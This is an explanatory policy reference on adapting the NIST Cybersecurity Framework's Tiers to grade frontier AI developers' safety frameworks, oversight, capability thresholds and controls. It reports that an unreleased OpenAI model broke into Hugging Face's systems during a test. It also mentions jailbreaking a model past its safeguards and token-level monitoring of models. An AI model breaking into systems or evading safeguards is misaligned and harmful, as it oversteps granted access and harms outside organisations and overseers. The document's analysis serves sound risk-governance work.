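# Grading Frontier AI Developers with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework's Tiers

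## The Cybersecurity Framework and developers' safety frameworks

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first wrote it for operators of critical infrastructure. Version 2.0, released in February 2024, is for organisations of any size in any sector. Organisations can use its four Tiers, which run from Partial to Adaptive, to describe how rigorously they govern and manage cybersecurity risk.

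Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, have written their own safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Outsiders can read these policies but have trouble telling how seriously a company carries them out. The CSF's Tiers are one possible common scale for judging this, although NIST wrote them for a different purpose.

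### What the CSF contains

NIST (2024) divides the CSF into three components: the Core, Profiles and Tiers. The Core is a list of outcomes, meaning conditions an organisation would want to be in, such as knowing what hardware it owns or finding an intruder quickly. NIST sorts the outcomes into six Functions, splits the Functions into 22 Categories, and splits those again into more specific Subcategories. The six Functions are:

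- Govern: the organisation sets, communicates and monitors its strategy and policy for cybersecurity risk.
- Identify: it understands its current risks, including the assets and suppliers it depends on.
- Protect: it uses safeguards such as access control, staff training and data security.
- Detect: it finds and analyses possible attacks and compromises.
- Respond: it acts on an incident that it has detected.
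- Recover: it restores the assets and operations that the incident affected.

NIST draws the Functions as a wheel with Govern at the centre, because an organisation's strategy and policy shape its work under the other five. The Core doesn't prescribe how to achieve its outcomes. For example, one Subcategory under Govern is that the organisation states how much risk it will accept and keeps those statements up to date. The Subcategory doesn't specify how much risk that should be or how to decide it.

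A Profile records which of these outcomes an organisation achieves now (a Current Profile) or aims at (a Target Profile). NIST describes five steps for getting from one to the other. Suppose a frontier developer is worried about theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that let whoever holds them run it. The developer would work roughly as follows:

1. Scope the Profile. An organisation can have as many Profiles as it likes, so this one might cover only the weights and the systems that store or load them.
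2. Gather information: existing policies, risk priorities, safeguards already in place, the standards the company follows, and who is responsible for what.
3. Create the Profile, noting for each outcome how far the company achieves it today and how far it wants to.
4. Analyse the gaps and write a plan with priorities. The company might discover, say, that it logs every access to the weights but that nobody reads the logs at weekends.
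5. Carry out the plan and update the Profile, then repeat as often as necessary.

The Tiers describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages risk while it pursues the outcomes in the Core. Two developers might both monitor their networks for intruders. At one, a single engineer set up the alarms after a scare, and the practice would probably lapse if that engineer left. The other has a written policy on monitoring, a team that tests whether the alarms work, and a board that hears about it when they fail. Their Profiles could show the same result for monitoring, but the second developer should be at a higher Tier. The four Tiers are Partial (Tier 1), Risk Informed (Tier 2), Repeatable (Tier 3) and Adaptive (Tier 4), and NIST lets each organisation decide whether to use them.

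### What a safety framework contains

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic released the first version of its own that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them.

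The policies differ a good deal, but most of their contents fit under four headings common in other kinds of risk management. Risk identification means deciding which harms to worry about and how a model might lead to them. Risk analysis means testing how close a model is to having the abilities needed to cause those harms. Treatment covers the safeguards, including a halt. Governance covers who decides, under what rules, and who checks them. The table sorts METR's findings under these headings.

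| Part | What the policy contains | Policies that contain it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Threat models or risk categories | 12 |
| Analysis | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Analysis | Testing meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Analysis | Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Treatment | Security for model weights | 11 |
| Treatment | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
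| Treatment | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Treatment | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Governance | Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Governance | A process for updating the policy | 12 |

Every company promises accountability and updates. Fewer commit to the measures that could burden them most, such as stopping development or testing in a way that does not underestimate the model. The counts include any policy with some text on the subject, so a vague intention to explore outside oversight counts the same as a detailed procedure.

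Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is among the more detailed frameworks on governance. A named Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy and decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover whether those procedures improved safety.

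These documents change quickly, so any grade based on them needs a date. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December. METR lists OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at Version 2, but it may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, saying that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0 in METR's December 2025 list.

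A new version can also change the kind of promise the document contains. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, of February 2026, instead separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for instance when it has clear evidence of a significant lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk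 is contained.

### From a capability threshold to a control

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A control is any safeguard that lowers risk. Some controls are technical. In 2024, Anthropic planned to combine limits on who gets access, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for responding to newly discovered ways around the filters. A decision not to deploy a model is also a control. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

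Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for models that could help an attacker write malware. Two of its four rows concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and one concerns automated research. OpenAI does track cybersecurity, using two thresholds that METR quotes. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it deploys the model, and suitable security while it develops it. A model reaches Critical when it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. A model that helped ordinary criminals produce much more dangerous malware would be a candidate for High, and one that could run a new kind of attack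 by itself would be a candidate for Critical.

OpenAI has already applied the higher threshold. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* concluded that it was, making Astra the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone directing the individual steps.

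OpenAI introduced some controls before that final classification, as the Critical threshold would require. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for about two weeks. It also added monitoring that samples every token (a word or piece of a word) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin estimated that this required roughly 20% more computing. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to make Astra broadly available but keep its most powerful cyber tools for a limited group of testers.

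All of this depends on the developer judging the model's abilities correctly, because a threshold can trigger a control only if someone notices that the model has crossed it. Earlier in the summer, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin writes that the new monitoring was not running on that model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

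### Risk tolerance and residual risk

Whether the controls are enough depends on risk tolerance and residual risk. Risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

Some invented numbers for the malware case may help. Suppose a developer estimates that, with no controls, there is a 2% chance per year that someone uses its model in an attack causing more than $1 billion of damage. It adds filters, watches accounts for suspicious use and restricts the strongest cyber tools to customers it has vetted. Suppose these controls together cut the chance by 90%. Then

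residual risk = 2% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2% per year.

If the developer's stated tolerance for damage on that scale is 0.1% per year, the residual risk is twice what it said it would accept. The developer could find a control that halves the remaining risk, or it could withhold the model. Raising its tolerance to 0.2% would also bring the risk within tolerance, but without reducing it.

Real safety frameworks rarely permit such a tidy calculation. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For the less demanding of its two weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic does promise to analyse the absolute risk remaining after its mitigations for each threat it covers. It then explains whether it thinks the benefits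 justify the risks it has identified, so the risk it will accept can change with the benefits it expects, and an outsider who disagrees with the decision has no fixed number to hold the company to.

The CSF would not supply that number either. A company could meet NIST's outcome on risk tolerance by adopting a high tolerance, announcing it clearly and reviewing it every year.

### What a Tier would be for

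Using the Tiers to help outsiders judge frontier AI developers is a proposal. NIST does not grade AI developers, and it wrote the Tiers for organisations to apply to their own cybersecurity, for example as an internal benchmark.

The proposal also stretches the CSF's subject matter. Protecting model weights from theft is ordinary cybersecurity, and NIST explicitly says that the CSF's outcomes apply to AI systems. But a paying customer who uses a model to write malware hasn't broken into the developer's network, and the victims are other people. For the wider risks of AI, NIST points to its separate AI Risk Management Framework, which has its own Functions and outcomes. The first version of that framework, published in 2023, has no Tiers, so anyone who wants a NIST scale of rigour for developers has to adapt the Tiers from the CSF.

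The harder problem is that a developer can manage risk more rigorously than another and still be less safe. The developer in the malware example estimated its risk and found that it exceeded a stated limit. A second developer might have no estimate and no stated limit, but a model too weak to be of much use to an attacker. The first would presumably earn the higher Tier because its risk management is more rigorous, even though the second has the lower residual risk for now. A Tier could still be worth having if developers with better processes usually keep their risk lower as their models improve, and if outsiders can see enough of the process to grade it.

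## What a Tier rates, and why NIST said it is not a maturity level

CSF 2.0 fully describes the Tiers only in a two-page appendix table, which NIST calls a "notional illustration". One column covers risk governance, which corresponds to the Govern Function, and the other covers risk management, which corresponds to the remaining five Functions. The table below condenses both columns.

| Tier | Risk governance | Risk management |
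|---|---|---|
| 1: Partial | The organisation applies its risk strategy ad hoc and sets priorities with no formal link to objectives or threats | Little awareness of risk across the organisation; case-by-case handling; little knowledge of suppliers' risks |
| 2: Risk Informed | Management approves practices, which may not be organisation-wide policy; objectives, threats or business needs shape priorities | Awareness but no organisation-wide approach; assessments that the organisation seldom repeats; informal sharing of information |
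| 3: Repeatable | Formal policy, which staff carry out as intended and review; regular updates | An organisation-wide approach; consistent methods; accurate monitoring; skilled staff; formal action on suppliers' risks |
| 4: Adaptive | Executives treat cybersecurity risk like financial risk; the budget reflects current and predicted risk; risk management is part of the culture | Practices change with lessons learned and predictive indicators; timely response to sophisticated threats; near real-time information on suppliers |

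At a frontier developer in Tier 1, an engineer might tighten access to the model weights after reading about a theft at another company. Nobody has compared the weights with the other things worth protecting, and the next team to copy them to a new machine might never hear about the new restrictions.

At Tier 2 the company has a reason for its priorities. Its security manager approves a rule on access because the weights are what a foreign intelligence service would most want to steal. But the rule may apply to only one division. The company has assessed the risk once and has no schedule for reassessing it. It knows that staff at its cloud provider could access the weights, but only some of its managers raise this in contract talks.

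At Tier 3, a practice that a manager approved becomes a policy for the whole company. Staff must carry out the policy as intended, and the company must review it and update it as threats and technology change. A written agreement commits the cloud provider to baseline requirements, and the company checks that the provider meets them. Security executives talk regularly with the other executives, so whoever is planning a new data centre hears about the risk to the weights before signing the lease.

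At Tier 4 the company also acts on what it expects to happen. If it sees signs that attackers are becoming interested in AI companies, it could change its defences before anyone attacks. Its executives consider the risk of theft alongside financial risks, and its budget depends partly on a forecast of that risk and on how much of it the company will tolerate.

### How version 1.1 divided the same text

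Most of this wording is older than the two columns. In version 1.1 of the CSF, NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2018), each Tier had three parts:

- Risk management process: how formal the organisation's practices are, and how it sets priorities and revises its practices.
- Integrated risk management program: how far awareness and consistent practice extend across the organisation, up to its senior executives.
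- External participation: whether the organisation understands whom it depends on and who depends on it, and whether it exchanges information with them.

When NIST moved to two columns, it arranged the text from these parts differently depending on the Tier. For the first three Tiers, it put most of the text on the risk management process in the governance column. For Tier 4, it put most of that text in the management column and used the old text on the integrated program, almost word for word, in the governance column.

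As a result, neither column follows a single quality from bottom to top. At Tier 3 of the governance column, the organisation regularly updates its practices as threats change. The natural next step is continuous improvement, but that appears in the management column at Tier 4. Tier 4 of the governance column instead covers budgets and culture, neither of which the column mentions at any lower Tier. An "organization-wide approach" to managing risk appears at Tier 3 in one column and at Tier 4 in the other.

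The final version 2.0 dropped part of the text on external participation. Under version 1.1, an organisation at Tier 3 or 4 understood its dependents as well as its dependencies, and it knew the supply chain risks of both the products it provided and the products it used. NIST's *Public Draft* (2023) of version 2.0 kept much of this in a third column on third-party risks, where a Tier 4 organisation proactively managed its relationships with dependents such as customers. In the final version, the sentences on suppliers cover only what the organisation acquires and uses.

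This matters for grading AI developers because many of the people a frontier model could harm are outside the company that built it. Version 1.1 would not have covered all of them. NIST was mainly concerned then with products that were counterfeit, badly made or secretly malicious, which is a different problem from a customer using a working model to write malware.

### Words that ask for success

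A Tier describes how an organisation manages risk, and some of the table's descriptions cover how well it carries out its procedures, not only whether it has them. At Tier 3 the organisation "consistently and accurately monitors" the risks to its assets. At Tier 4 it responds "in a timely and effective manner" to sophisticated threats.

A company can't establish either of these from its policy documents. If an intruder spent six months in the system that stores the weights and the monitoring reported nothing, the monitoring was not accurate, however good the written procedure. Tier 3 also describes an organisation with consistent methods in place "to respond effectively" to changes in risk, and that phrase is ambiguous. One grader might accept methods that look as if they would work, while another might ask whether they had worked the last time the company needed them.

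So anyone who awards Tier 3 or 4 needs evidence of performance, and a serious failure can count against the grade by definition. That would complicate any study of whether companies at higher Tiers have fewer failures. Even so, a Tier doesn't measure residual risk. A developer might respond quickly and well to every attack it detects and still face attackers so capable that a theft remains likely.

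### NIST's denials

NIST has twice said that the Tiers are not maturity levels, which are steps on a scale for assessing an organisation, each with fixed criteria and each building on the one below. In its *Cybersecurity Framework FAQs Framework Components*, posted in September 2015 and updated in August 2016, NIST wrote that the Tiers "are not intended to be maturity levels". They were meant to help an organisation review its activities and decide whether its risk management was sufficient, given its mission, the regulations it faced and its appetite for risk. NIST encouraged moving to a higher Tier when that would reduce risk and be cost-effective.

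On this account, the same Tier can be enough for one organisation and too low for another. A bakery with a website and a card reader might reasonably stop at Tier 2, whereas a bank at Tier 2 should probably worry. I think this is a weak reason to deny that the Tiers are maturity levels, because a software buyer can also decide that a supplier halfway up a maturity scale is good enough.

In Version 1.1, released in 2018, NIST stated more flatly that "Tiers do not represent maturity levels". It added that success in using the CSF depends on achieving the outcomes in the organisation's Target Profile, "and not upon Tier determination". Suppose a developer's Target Profile includes having someone review every unusual access to the weights within an hour. The developer succeeds, in NIST's sense, when someone does so, and calling itself Tier 4 would not make up for missed reviews.

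NIST did not keep Tiers and Profiles entirely separate, though. In the same document, it advised that a Target Profile should reflect the "criteria within the target Implementation Tier", so a company that achieved its Target Profile would also have gone some way towards meeting the Tier. It also listed determining the current Tier as one way for an organisation to evaluate its approach to risk, but warned against relying on "artificial indicators" of progress. NIST therefore accepted that an organisation could determine its Tier, but objected to using that Tier as the measure of success.

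### What happened to the denial in version 2.0

Many users took the Tiers as a measure of maturity anyway. NIST (2023) acknowledged this in a concept paper it issued that January, before drafting version 2.0. It had received feedback that organisations used the Tiers to set internal goals, describe their security to others and help measure the maturity of their programmes. NIST said version 2.0 would better explain how the Tiers relate to maturity models but would not include a distinct maturity model for the outcomes in the Core. Organisations differ in their risks, priorities and systems, and NIST did not want to impose a single method of assessment.

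In the passages on Tiers in its August 2023 public draft, NIST no longer said that Tiers are not maturity levels. It made a milder point: "Not all organizations need to be at a particular Tier".

Several commenters on the draft wanted NIST to go further in addressing maturity. Ali (2023) suggested relabelling the Tiers as "maturity levels or maturity tiers". A reviewer at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) proposed "Cybersecurity Maturity Levels" as the title of the figure that shows them. Lane (2023), in *Feedback on CSF 2.0 Public Draft*, found the statement in version 1.1 confusing and asked for guidance on measuring maturity against other frameworks. The Cloud Security Alliance (2023), an industry body, asked for assessment guidance for different maturity levels and a formal guide to evaluating compliance.

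NIST did not rename the Tiers or restore its denial that they are maturity levels. The final version's passages on Tiers contain no statement about maturity levels and omit the sentence that based success on the Target Profile. NIST may have changed its mind, thought the point settled, or just been shortening the text, so the omission is not evidence that it now regards the Tiers as maturity levels. NIST did keep the advice that the Tiers should complement an organisation's own method of managing risk, not replace it.

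The explanation that NIST had promised, of how the Tiers relate to maturity models, is not in those passages either.

### Organisations choose their Tier and may rewrite it

Eight months after the final version, NIST (2024) published a short *Quick-Start Guide for Using the CSF Tiers*. It doesn't discuss maturity models, but it shows how much NIST leaves to the organisation. The leadership generally selects the Tier, and can choose one for the whole organisation or separate ones for particular Functions or Categories. NIST advises against setting Tiers for individual Subcategories, because that gives a poorer sense of how the organisation manages risk. An organisation interested only in governance can ignore the management column.

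In NIST's example, the leadership decides that the organisation should be at Tier 2 for Identify and Protect. The Current Profile then records how well the organisation achieves the Tier 2 characteristics in each Category of those Functions, and the Target Profile lists the improvements it needs to achieve them fully. Here the Tier is a target that the leadership picks before anyone measures anything. An outside grader would work in the opposite order, looking at a company's practices and then deciding which Tier they fit. (Who ought to set the target for a company whose failures would mostly hurt other people is a separate question.)

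The organisation can also change what the Tiers mean. NIST says organisations may reuse the descriptions in the appendix, customise them, write new ones or use a set they already have. Two developers could therefore both truthfully say they were at Tier 3 and mean different things, for example if only one had kept NIST's requirement that staff carry out policies as intended.

NIST writes in the guide that the Tiers capture an organisation's "outcomes", whereas in version 2.0 it says that they reflect "practices". Outcomes in the CSF are the conditions listed in the Core, so the guide's wording does not show that a Tier measures results such as a low number of break-ins.

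### What a staged maturity model looks like

The classic example of a staged maturity model is the software Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed around 1990. The US Department of Defense funded the work because it wanted a way to judge its software contractors. The model has five levels: Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Managed and Optimizing. "Repeatable" is the second level in the CMM but the third of four Tiers in the CSF, so the shared name doesn't mean the two ratings are equivalent.

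Every CMM level above the lowest has a fixed list of areas in which the organisation must meet stated goals. Level 2 has six, including managing requirements, planning projects and keeping track of different versions of the software. Level 3 adds others, such as training and having programmers review each other's work. The levels are cumulative, so a company with excellent reviews but no control over its software versions would remain at level 1.

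A trained team appraises a company by interviewing staff and examining documents from real projects. The company can commission an appraisal for its own purposes, or a buyer can send in a team before awarding a contract. The company doesn't choose its level and can't rewrite the goals for a level it has failed to reach.

By contrast, the CSF's Tiers have no goals that every organisation must meet, no rule that a higher Tier requires everything in the lower ones, and no appraisal procedure. *Why Are NIST CSF Tiers Not A Maturity Model?*, from the organisation behind the Secure Controls Framework (a catalogue of security controls), draws the same contrast. It says people often view the Tiers as a capability maturity model that they can assess against, although the CSF doesn't contain one in the traditional sense.

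### Can the Tiers serve as a maturity scale anyway?

Someone who wants to grade companies by Tier could accept all of that and still argue that the Tiers can work as maturity levels, whatever NIST intended. They would say that the Tiers are in order, each builds on the one below, the descriptions can serve as criteria, and an outsider can assess a company against them.

The easiest premise to defend is that the Tiers are ordered. NIST itself calls them a progression, from improvised responses to quick adaptation and continuous improvement. This order doesn't mean that every organisation should aim for the top. NIST encourages organisations to move up when their risks or mandates are greater, or when the benefits exceed the costs. Similarly, a health service can rank its clinics by how much surgery they are equipped to perform without wanting every clinic to do the most complex operations.

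It is less clear that each Tier builds on the one below. Some topics do develop from Tier to Tier, such as information sharing, which is informal at Tier 2, routine at Tier 3 and constant at Tier 4. But others are missing from some Tiers, with staff skills appearing only at Tier 3 and the budget only at Tier 4. A developer could therefore base its security budget on a careful forecast, as Tier 4 requires, while many of its staff lacked the skills that Tier 3 requires. NIST has no rule for this case. A grader could add their own, requiring a company to meet every lower description first, as in the CMM. That seems sensible to me, but it would lower some companies' grades.

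The descriptions would also need work before they could serve as criteria. Words such as "regularly" and "routinely" don't specify how often. At Tier 2, management has approved the organisation's practices, but these "may not be established as organization-wide policy". Because of the word "may", that description fits a company with such a policy as well as one without, so it can't help a grader tell them apart. And if each company can rewrite the descriptions, their grades are not comparable. A grader can avoid this by using the same text for every company. The resulting scale would be the grader's own adaptation of NIST's and should be labelled as such.

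The remaining option is assessment by an outsider, which version 1.1 partly supports. NIST wrote there that an organisation could characterise the state of its cybersecurity internally or seek a third-party assessment. Third-party assessors would presumably have the organisation's cooperation, as a CMM team does, but someone grading a frontier developer from published documents often would not.

Tier grades may also be unreliable. Jones (2023) wrote *NIST CSF v2.0 Concept Paper Feedback* as chairman of the FAIR Institute, which promotes methods for quantifying cybersecurity risk. He listed accurate and reliable benchmarking among the CSF's objectives, but noted that the CSF did not highlight accuracy or reliability as criteria. Because NIST provides no scoring method, two competent graders could read the same evidence about a company and place it a Tier apart. Having several graders assess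 the same evidence before any grades are published would show how often they disagree.

People often put a text to good use in ways its writers did not intend, so NIST's stated intentions don't defeat the argument. They do help explain the loose wording. NIST wrote the Tiers for people discussing their own organisation, who know roughly what "regularly" means there and can ask each other if they disagree. An outsider comparing rival companies can't rely on that shared knowledge, and a company that receives a low grade has good reason to dispute the wording.

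I think the argument works only if the grader first adds a fixed text, a rule about lower Tiers, and an assessment procedure. Those additions would make the Tiers an ordinary staged maturity model.

### The Tiers that NIST planned for AI

NIST once intended to have Tiers for AI as well. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (December 2021) proposed a structure similar to the CSF's, with a Core, Profiles and Implementation Tiers. The Tiers would help people decide, and tell others, whether an organisation had sufficient processes and resources to manage its AI risks. Resources, which included engineering tools, infrastructure and engineers with the right expertise, would have counted for more than they do in the CSF's Tiers. NIST did not specify the number of Tiers or describe any of them, but it asked reviewers whether the structure would enable users to manage AI risks.

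Three months later NIST had taken the Tiers out. In a note in the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, dated 17 March 2022, NIST says that it might add them later "if stakeholders consider them to be a helpful feature", and invites comments. The note gives no reason for the removal. Elsewhere in the draft, NIST says that nobody should use the framework to certify an AI system. A reluctance to see companies graded would fit with that, but NIST did not connect that statement to the removal of the Tiers.

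Six researchers affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley wrote in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) that Implementation Tiers would probably not have great value for many users, but did not elaborate. They added that leaving the Tiers out might avoid confusion with the risk tiers of the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. Readers could easily confuse the two, because a high tier under the AI Act means that an AI system's use is dangerous, while a high NIST Tier reflects well on the organisation. They could misread a Tier grade published for an AI developer today in the same way.

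The researchers wrote this letter six weeks after NIST removed the Tiers, so it can't be the reason for the removal. It might have contributed to NIST's decision not to restore them in the first full version in January 2023, but a single brief comment is weak evidence of that.

In a comment on a different passage of the draft, Barrett and colleagues also accepted that adaptive strategies are often appropriate when uncertainty is large, but argued that they are inadequate by themselves for hazards already known to be catastrophic and irreversible. This bears on the top Tier, which is called Adaptive. A company can learn from a stolen password and do better next time, but if the first incident could be a catastrophe, it needs adequate safeguards beforehand. The CSF's description of the Adaptive Tier includes predictive indicators as well as lessons learned, so the Tier is not purely reactive.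 But the description doesn't require an organisation to identify the failures that must not happen even once.

NIST is now revising the AI framework, and nothing announced by spring 2026 suggested the Tiers would return. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove language including references to misinformation and climate change. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies that use the framework, the framework's four core functions would remain, and NIST had not published version 1.1 by late March. In May, the reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* still listed no timeline for a draft.

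NIST has been applying the CSF to AI through a Profile. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes a draft, open for comment until January 2026, that suggests which outcomes organisations should prioritise when they secure their AI systems, use AI for defence, or face attackers who use AI.

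## The four Tiers rewritten for a frontier AI developer

An outsider who grades developers by Tier needs to apply the same descriptions to all of them, and needs a rule for a developer that meets only some of a Tier's descriptions. The table adapts the Tiers to a developer's work on severe risks from its models. The adaptation is this reference's own, and NIST has not endorsed it.

| Tier | Governance | Management | Observable sign |
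|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Partial | Nobody has approved a policy on severe risk; each project leader decides which dangers matter | Staff run tests case by case, often after someone raises a worry; safeguards vary from model to model | The company has test results for some models and no stated reason for lacking them for others |
| 2: Risk Informed | Management has approved thresholds and safeguards with particular threats in mind, but they bind only some teams or models | The company tests the models its rules cover, with no schedule for testing again; it knows that suppliers and customers can add to the risk but responds inconsistently | Test reports accompany major public releases, but none exist for models that only staff use |
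| 3: Repeatable | A written policy binds the whole company and names who decides and who checks; the company follows it and reviews it at least once a year | Skilled staff apply the same methods to every model, including internal ones, and test again after significant changes; contracts set minimum safeguards for suppliers and business customers | Every model in the company's inventory has a dated record of its tests, the resulting decision and who made it |
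| 4: Adaptive | The board sets budgets and launch dates using a forecast of the next model's abilities and a stated risk tolerance | The company revises its plans and safeguards in response to that forecast and to incidents, including other developers'; it checks old forecasts against what the models could do | A dated forecast exists from before the model did, along with a record of what the company changed because of it |

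Each column gets its own grade. A company reaches a Tier in a column only if it does everything that column describes at that Tier and the ones below. Shortcomings described at lower Tiers, such as the missing schedule at Tier 2, don't apply to higher ones. If someone needs a single grade, the lower of the two is safer, since a good policy is of little use to a company that tests its models badly.

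Suppose a developer trains a coding model only for its own engineers. If its policy requires a cybersecurity test "before release", the engineers could use the model for months without anyone testing it. That developer is at Tier 2, however good its tests of public models are. NIST's Tier 3 describes an organisation-wide approach, but a policy can apply to every department and still not cover every model, so the adapted text mentions internal models explicitly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies approve internal use than about how they approve releases.

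The step from Tier 3 to Tier 4 depends on forecasts, which can be wrong. A developer might predict modest progress, prepare for it conscientiously, and then find that the new model is much more capable than its safeguards can handle. The table therefore requires Tier 4 companies to check their old forecasts. A company can keep the grade after one bad forecast, but should lose it if it keeps underestimating its models and doesn't change its method.

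### Where the translation is easy

The descriptions of policy and roles need little change, because they concern how a company organises itself and would apply almost unchanged to a chemical plant. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. Most of those standards make top management accountable for managing risk and a separate body accountable for overseeing it. Some of the developers had similar arrangements. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group was responsible for managing risks and a board committee had an oversight role.

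The comparison also found gaps relevant to the higher Tiers. The standards emphasize that the people responsible for risk need enough resources, but most of the developers' documents were vague about this or left it out. The standards also call for continual improvement in how well the whole system works, whereas the developers tended to write only about future updates. Frequent new versions of a policy may improve it or loosen it, so a grader can't treat them as a sign of Tier 4.

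Tier 4's constant sharing of information with authorised third parties also translates well to AI developers, but some of that information would be about ways to get around a model's safeguards, which attackers would also like to have. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) therefore advises anyone who compiles such methods to consider limiting public access. Software companies handle a similar problem by telling a product's maker about a flaw first and publishing the details once a fix is available. That works less well when nobody knows how to fix a flaw in a frontier model. A grader shouldn't mark a developer down for keeping such details from the public if it shares them with other developers who need them.

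### When the product is the danger

The CSF is mainly for protecting an organisation's own assets, but a developer's product can also harm outsiders. Ee and colleagues distinguish an attack's "effect on model", as when someone poisons the training data, from its "effect on world", as when someone uses the model to send convincing fraudulent emails to thousands of people.

One attacker can do both, for instance by tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards and then having it write malware. But if the developer had never given the model safeguards against writing malware, the attacker would have nothing to break. A security team looking for intrusions would see a customer using the product normally, and the company would record fewer security incidents than a competitor whose filters customers sometimes defeat. A scale that covered only attacks on the developer would therefore give a better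 rating to the company with no filters.

The CSF takes some account of outsiders. Its Core includes understanding the risk to individuals as well as to the organisation, and considering what external stakeholders need and expect. But a hospital that loses its records to malware may never have heard of the company whose model helped write the malware. Three of the CSF's terms need new meanings to cover that hospital.

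**Asset.** In the CSF, assets include data, software, services and people, and an organisation ranks them partly by their importance to its mission. Model weights are an asset, but they are also the source of danger. Ranking models by commercial importance would put a company's bestseller at the top and an experimental biology model near the bottom, although the biology model might be much more dangerous. For severe-risk work, the developer should rank models by the harm they could do to anyone. It also can't always put keeping systems running first. Under Recover, an organisation restores normal operations after an incident, but a developer that finds customers planning an attack with its model may need to leave the model switched off.

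**Supplier.** A developer buys from chipmakers, cloud companies and data vendors, and the CSF's text on suppliers applies easily to these companies. But the developer also supplies businesses that connect its model to tools and data it has never tested. After OpenAI launched GPT-4, for example, Ee and colleagues saw a large community of outside programmers start building autonomous agents with it. Ziosi and colleagues point out in *Open Problems* that there is no standard way to list such dependencies or to decide who is responsible where one company's system meets another's. The adapted Tier 3 uses contracts for both suppliers and business customers. Contracts do little to stop a customer who intends to break them, so the developer still has to watch for misuse.

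**Threat environment.** Most users of the CSF face threats from criminals, hostile states and disloyal staff. A developer also has to consider its paying customers and possibly its own models, since an OpenAI model has already broken into another company's systems during a test. A developer also changes the threat environment by releasing products. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a moderately resourced gang that uses AI to collect email addresses, write ransomware and compose the messages that deliver it. Each attack takes less time and skill, so the gang can attack more small businesses and succeed more often. Most organisations can take such gangs as given and prepare for them, but a developer at Tier 4 would have to forecast how many more gangs its next model will make capable of such attacks.

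### Earlier adaptations

Ee and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wanted developers to check their defences in three ways: by the functions a company must perform, by the stages of a model's life, and by the methods attackers use. They recommended starting with functions, because NIST had already worked these out in the most detail. The CSF had five functions at the time, and NIST later added a sixth, Govern. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) has its own four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

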